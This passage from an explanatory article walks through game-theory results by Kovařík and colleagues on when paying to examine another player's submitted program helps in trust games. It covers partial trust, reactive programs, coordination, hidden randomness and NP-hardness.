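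When Alice plays in person, this threat isn't credible. If she walked out after finding that Bob's program cooperates 99% of the time, she would give up an expected 18.8. Bob knows this, so he can lower the rate a little at a time. The folk theorems don't have this problem because submitted programs always carry out their threats.

In this game, Alice only needs to be able to commit herself in advance. Suppose that examining still costs 2 and Bob's program can't read Alice's instructions, but she commits to walking out if she examines his program and finds any chance that it will defect. A program that cooperates 99% of the time then earns Bob nothing when she examines it, just like one that always defects. Bob therefore does best to submit a program that either always cooperates or always defects, and the earlier calculation applies. He submits a defecting program 2% of the time, Alice examines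 80% of the time, and she expects 17.6 while he expects 20. She never has to walk out on a program that usually cooperates, because Bob never submits one.

In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out such threats limits how widely their results apply.

### Partial trust

Alice can also protect herself without a threat if she has a safer way to accept Bob's offer. Kovařík and colleagues add the option of partial trust. For example, Alice might secretly register the business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. Both players would then earn less if the program cooperated, but it could steal less from her:

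| | Alice walks out | Alice trusts partially | Alice trusts fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program cooperates | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| Program defects | 0, 0 | −25, 25 | −100, 100 |

If the program cooperates with probability *k*, Alice expects 120*k* − 100 from full trust and 35*k* − 25 from partial trust. Full trust is at least as good only if *k* is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob sets *k* lower, Alice switches to partial trust, so he has a reason to stop at 88.2%. At that point she still expects about 5.9, which is enough to cover the fee of 2.

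Bob can't submit this program every time, because Alice would then stop examining. In equilibrium, with some probability *x*, he instead submits a program that always defects. Alice chooses between examining and blind partial trust. Against the 88.2% program, full and partial trust both give her 5.9, so her two options differ only in that examining lowers her payoff by 2 but saves her 25 if the program always defects. She is indifferent when 25*x* = 2, so *x* is 8%.

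If she examines, the 88.2% program earns Bob about 29.4 and the defecting program earns him 0. If she blindly gives partial trust, they earn him about 11.8 and 25. He is indifferent when

29.4*e* + 11.8(1 − *e*) = 25(1 − *e*),

which gives *e* = 9/29, or about 31%. Alice then expects about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, so both gain from the possibility of examination.

Bob could also try a program that cooperates less than 88.2% of the time but often enough for Alice to prefer partial trust to walking out. The lowest such rate is 5/7, or about 71.4%, and it gives him only about 14.3, so the equilibrium holds.

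| Game | What an examination reveals | Alice expects | Bob expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trust or none | The program's move | 17.6 | 20 |
| Full trust or none | Its probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Partial trust possible | Its probabilities | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Partial trust helps because it has a better ratio of gain to loss. Alice risks 25 to gain 10, compared with 100 to gain 20 under full trust. If she instead had to risk 50 to gain 10, partial trust would be no better than tossing a coin between full trust and walking out, which she could already do. Bob could then push her payoff down to 0 again.

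Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to any number of levels of trust. Their result requires that Bob have only two moves, cooperate and defect, and that higher trust increase both players' gains from cooperation, Alice's loss from defection and Bob's gain from defection. Examination helps both players if it reduces the examiner's payoff by a small enough amount, some lower level of trust has a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust, and Bob values cooperating under full trust highly enough. Otherwise, Bob would settle for partial trust and cooperate less often.

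### When the program can react to Alice's move

In the game with partial trust, Bob's program must not be able to tell how much Alice trusts it. If it could tell, Bob could have it cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust and always defect under partial trust. Partial trust would then be useless to Alice, full trust would give her 0, and she would stop paying for examinations.

This problem arises in every finite two-player game where the program sees Alice's move before acting. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in such games, examining the program's probabilities adds no equilibrium that is better for both players than all the equilibria of the base game. They assume that the program never makes a move when another would be better for both.

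The proof uses the same idea. Bob's program can respond as harshly as possible to every move by Alice except one. Against that move, it can leave her with only as much as she could secure anyway, so she has no reason to examine the program. The original trust game is also of this kind, even though the players move at the same time. The program's move matters only if Alice trusts it, so Bob can choose the move as if he already knew that she trusted the program.

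### When the players also have to coordinate

Examining Bob's program can still be worthwhile if Alice learns something else from it, such as which of several projects the program has chosen. Suppose that Alice and the program each choose project A or project B, or opt out. If they choose different projects, both get 0. Anyone who opts out gets 1, and a player whose partner opts out gets 0. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game. If Alice trusts the program and it cooperates, each player gets 20, but if it defects, she gets −99 and Bob gets 40. If Alice walks out instead, Bob gets −99, and she gets 9 from project A or 10 from project B.

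If Alice can't examine Bob's program, both players opt out and get 1. If they started a project, Alice would walk out because Bob's program would defect if she trusted it, and Bob would lose 99.

If Alice knows the program's probabilities, she trusts it in project A only if it cooperates at least 90.8% of the time, and in project B only if the rate is at least 91.6%. At these minimum rates, Bob expects about 21.8 from A and 21.7 from B, so he slightly prefers A. Alice expects 9 from A and 10 from B, so she prefers B.

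With an examination fee of 2, in one equilibrium Bob submits a program for B with probability 7/9 and one for A with probability 2/9. Alice examines the program about 99% of the time and otherwise chooses B and trusts it. Examining gains her 9 whenever Bob has chosen A, so her average gain is 2, equal to the fee. Her expected payoff is about 7.8 and Bob's is about 21.7. Bob has to choose the project at random before submitting the program, so that Alice can read the result. His program still hides its random choice between cooperating and defecting, but if it defected too often, Alice would walk out and he would lose 99.

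Kovařík and colleagues prove that an examination helps in all games of this type if it reduces the examiner's payoff by a small enough amount and two conditions hold. First, no project must be best for both players at the rates Bob would choose. Second, Bob's payoff when Alice walks out of a project must be low enough. If the players need to coordinate but have no problem of trust, an examination can prevent mismatches, but it adds no equilibrium better than choosing the same project.

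### When hidden randomness protects cooperation

Sometimes both players are better off if Alice can't foresee a random draw. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. Bob's share goes into an account protected by a random four-letter password. If Alice guesses it, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999.

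There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so Alice has no reason to guess. If an easy examination could reveal the password in advance, she would steal the money. Bob would expect this and refuse to join the business. If the examination revealed only probabilities, she would learn that every password is equally likely, which wouldn't help her.

Kovařík and colleagues combine this example with partial trust and let Bob opt out. If Alice can foresee the program's random draws, Bob opts out, which leaves both players worse off than if Alice had walked out. If the examination shows her only the probabilities, both can gain from it, as in the partial-trust game.

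### Can one tell in advance whether examination will help?

For an examination that reveals probabilities, this question is NP-hard in general. A fast method that always answered it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for several meanings of "help", including an equilibrium with a higher payoff for both players, for either one, or in total.

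The proof starts with a known hard problem. Given two groups of people and a list of who knows whom, can one pick *k* people from each group so that everyone picked from one group knows everyone picked from the other? The researchers turn the list into a game that has an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 and 1 if such a selection exists, and otherwise only one with payoffs of 0 and 0. They adapt this step from *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024), which studies leaders that can also promise payments. They then add two trust games in which examination makes possible payoffs of 1 minus the fee and 1. Examination improves on the existing equilibria only if the selection doesn't exist, so anyone who can tell whether examination helps can also solve the original problem.

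If the examination reveals the program's move, the question is easier for typical games, whose payoffs have no coincidental ties. In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues show that if the fee is low enough, one can find all the equilibria of such a game in time proportional to the size of its payoff table. The question is hard for games with ties.

When the examination reveals only probabilities, Bob has infinitely many programs to choose from, but he needs to consider only a finite number of them. These are the programs at the extremes and those at which Alice's best reply changes. In the partial-trust game, they cooperate 0%, 71.4%, 88.2% and 100% of the time. The number to check can grow exponentially with the number of Bob's moves.

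All these results assume that Alice sees the exact probabilities. If she could only run the program, she would need several hundred runs to reliably tell one that cooperates 88.2% of the time from one that cooperates 83.3% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues leave the case where Alice samples the program repeatedly for future work.
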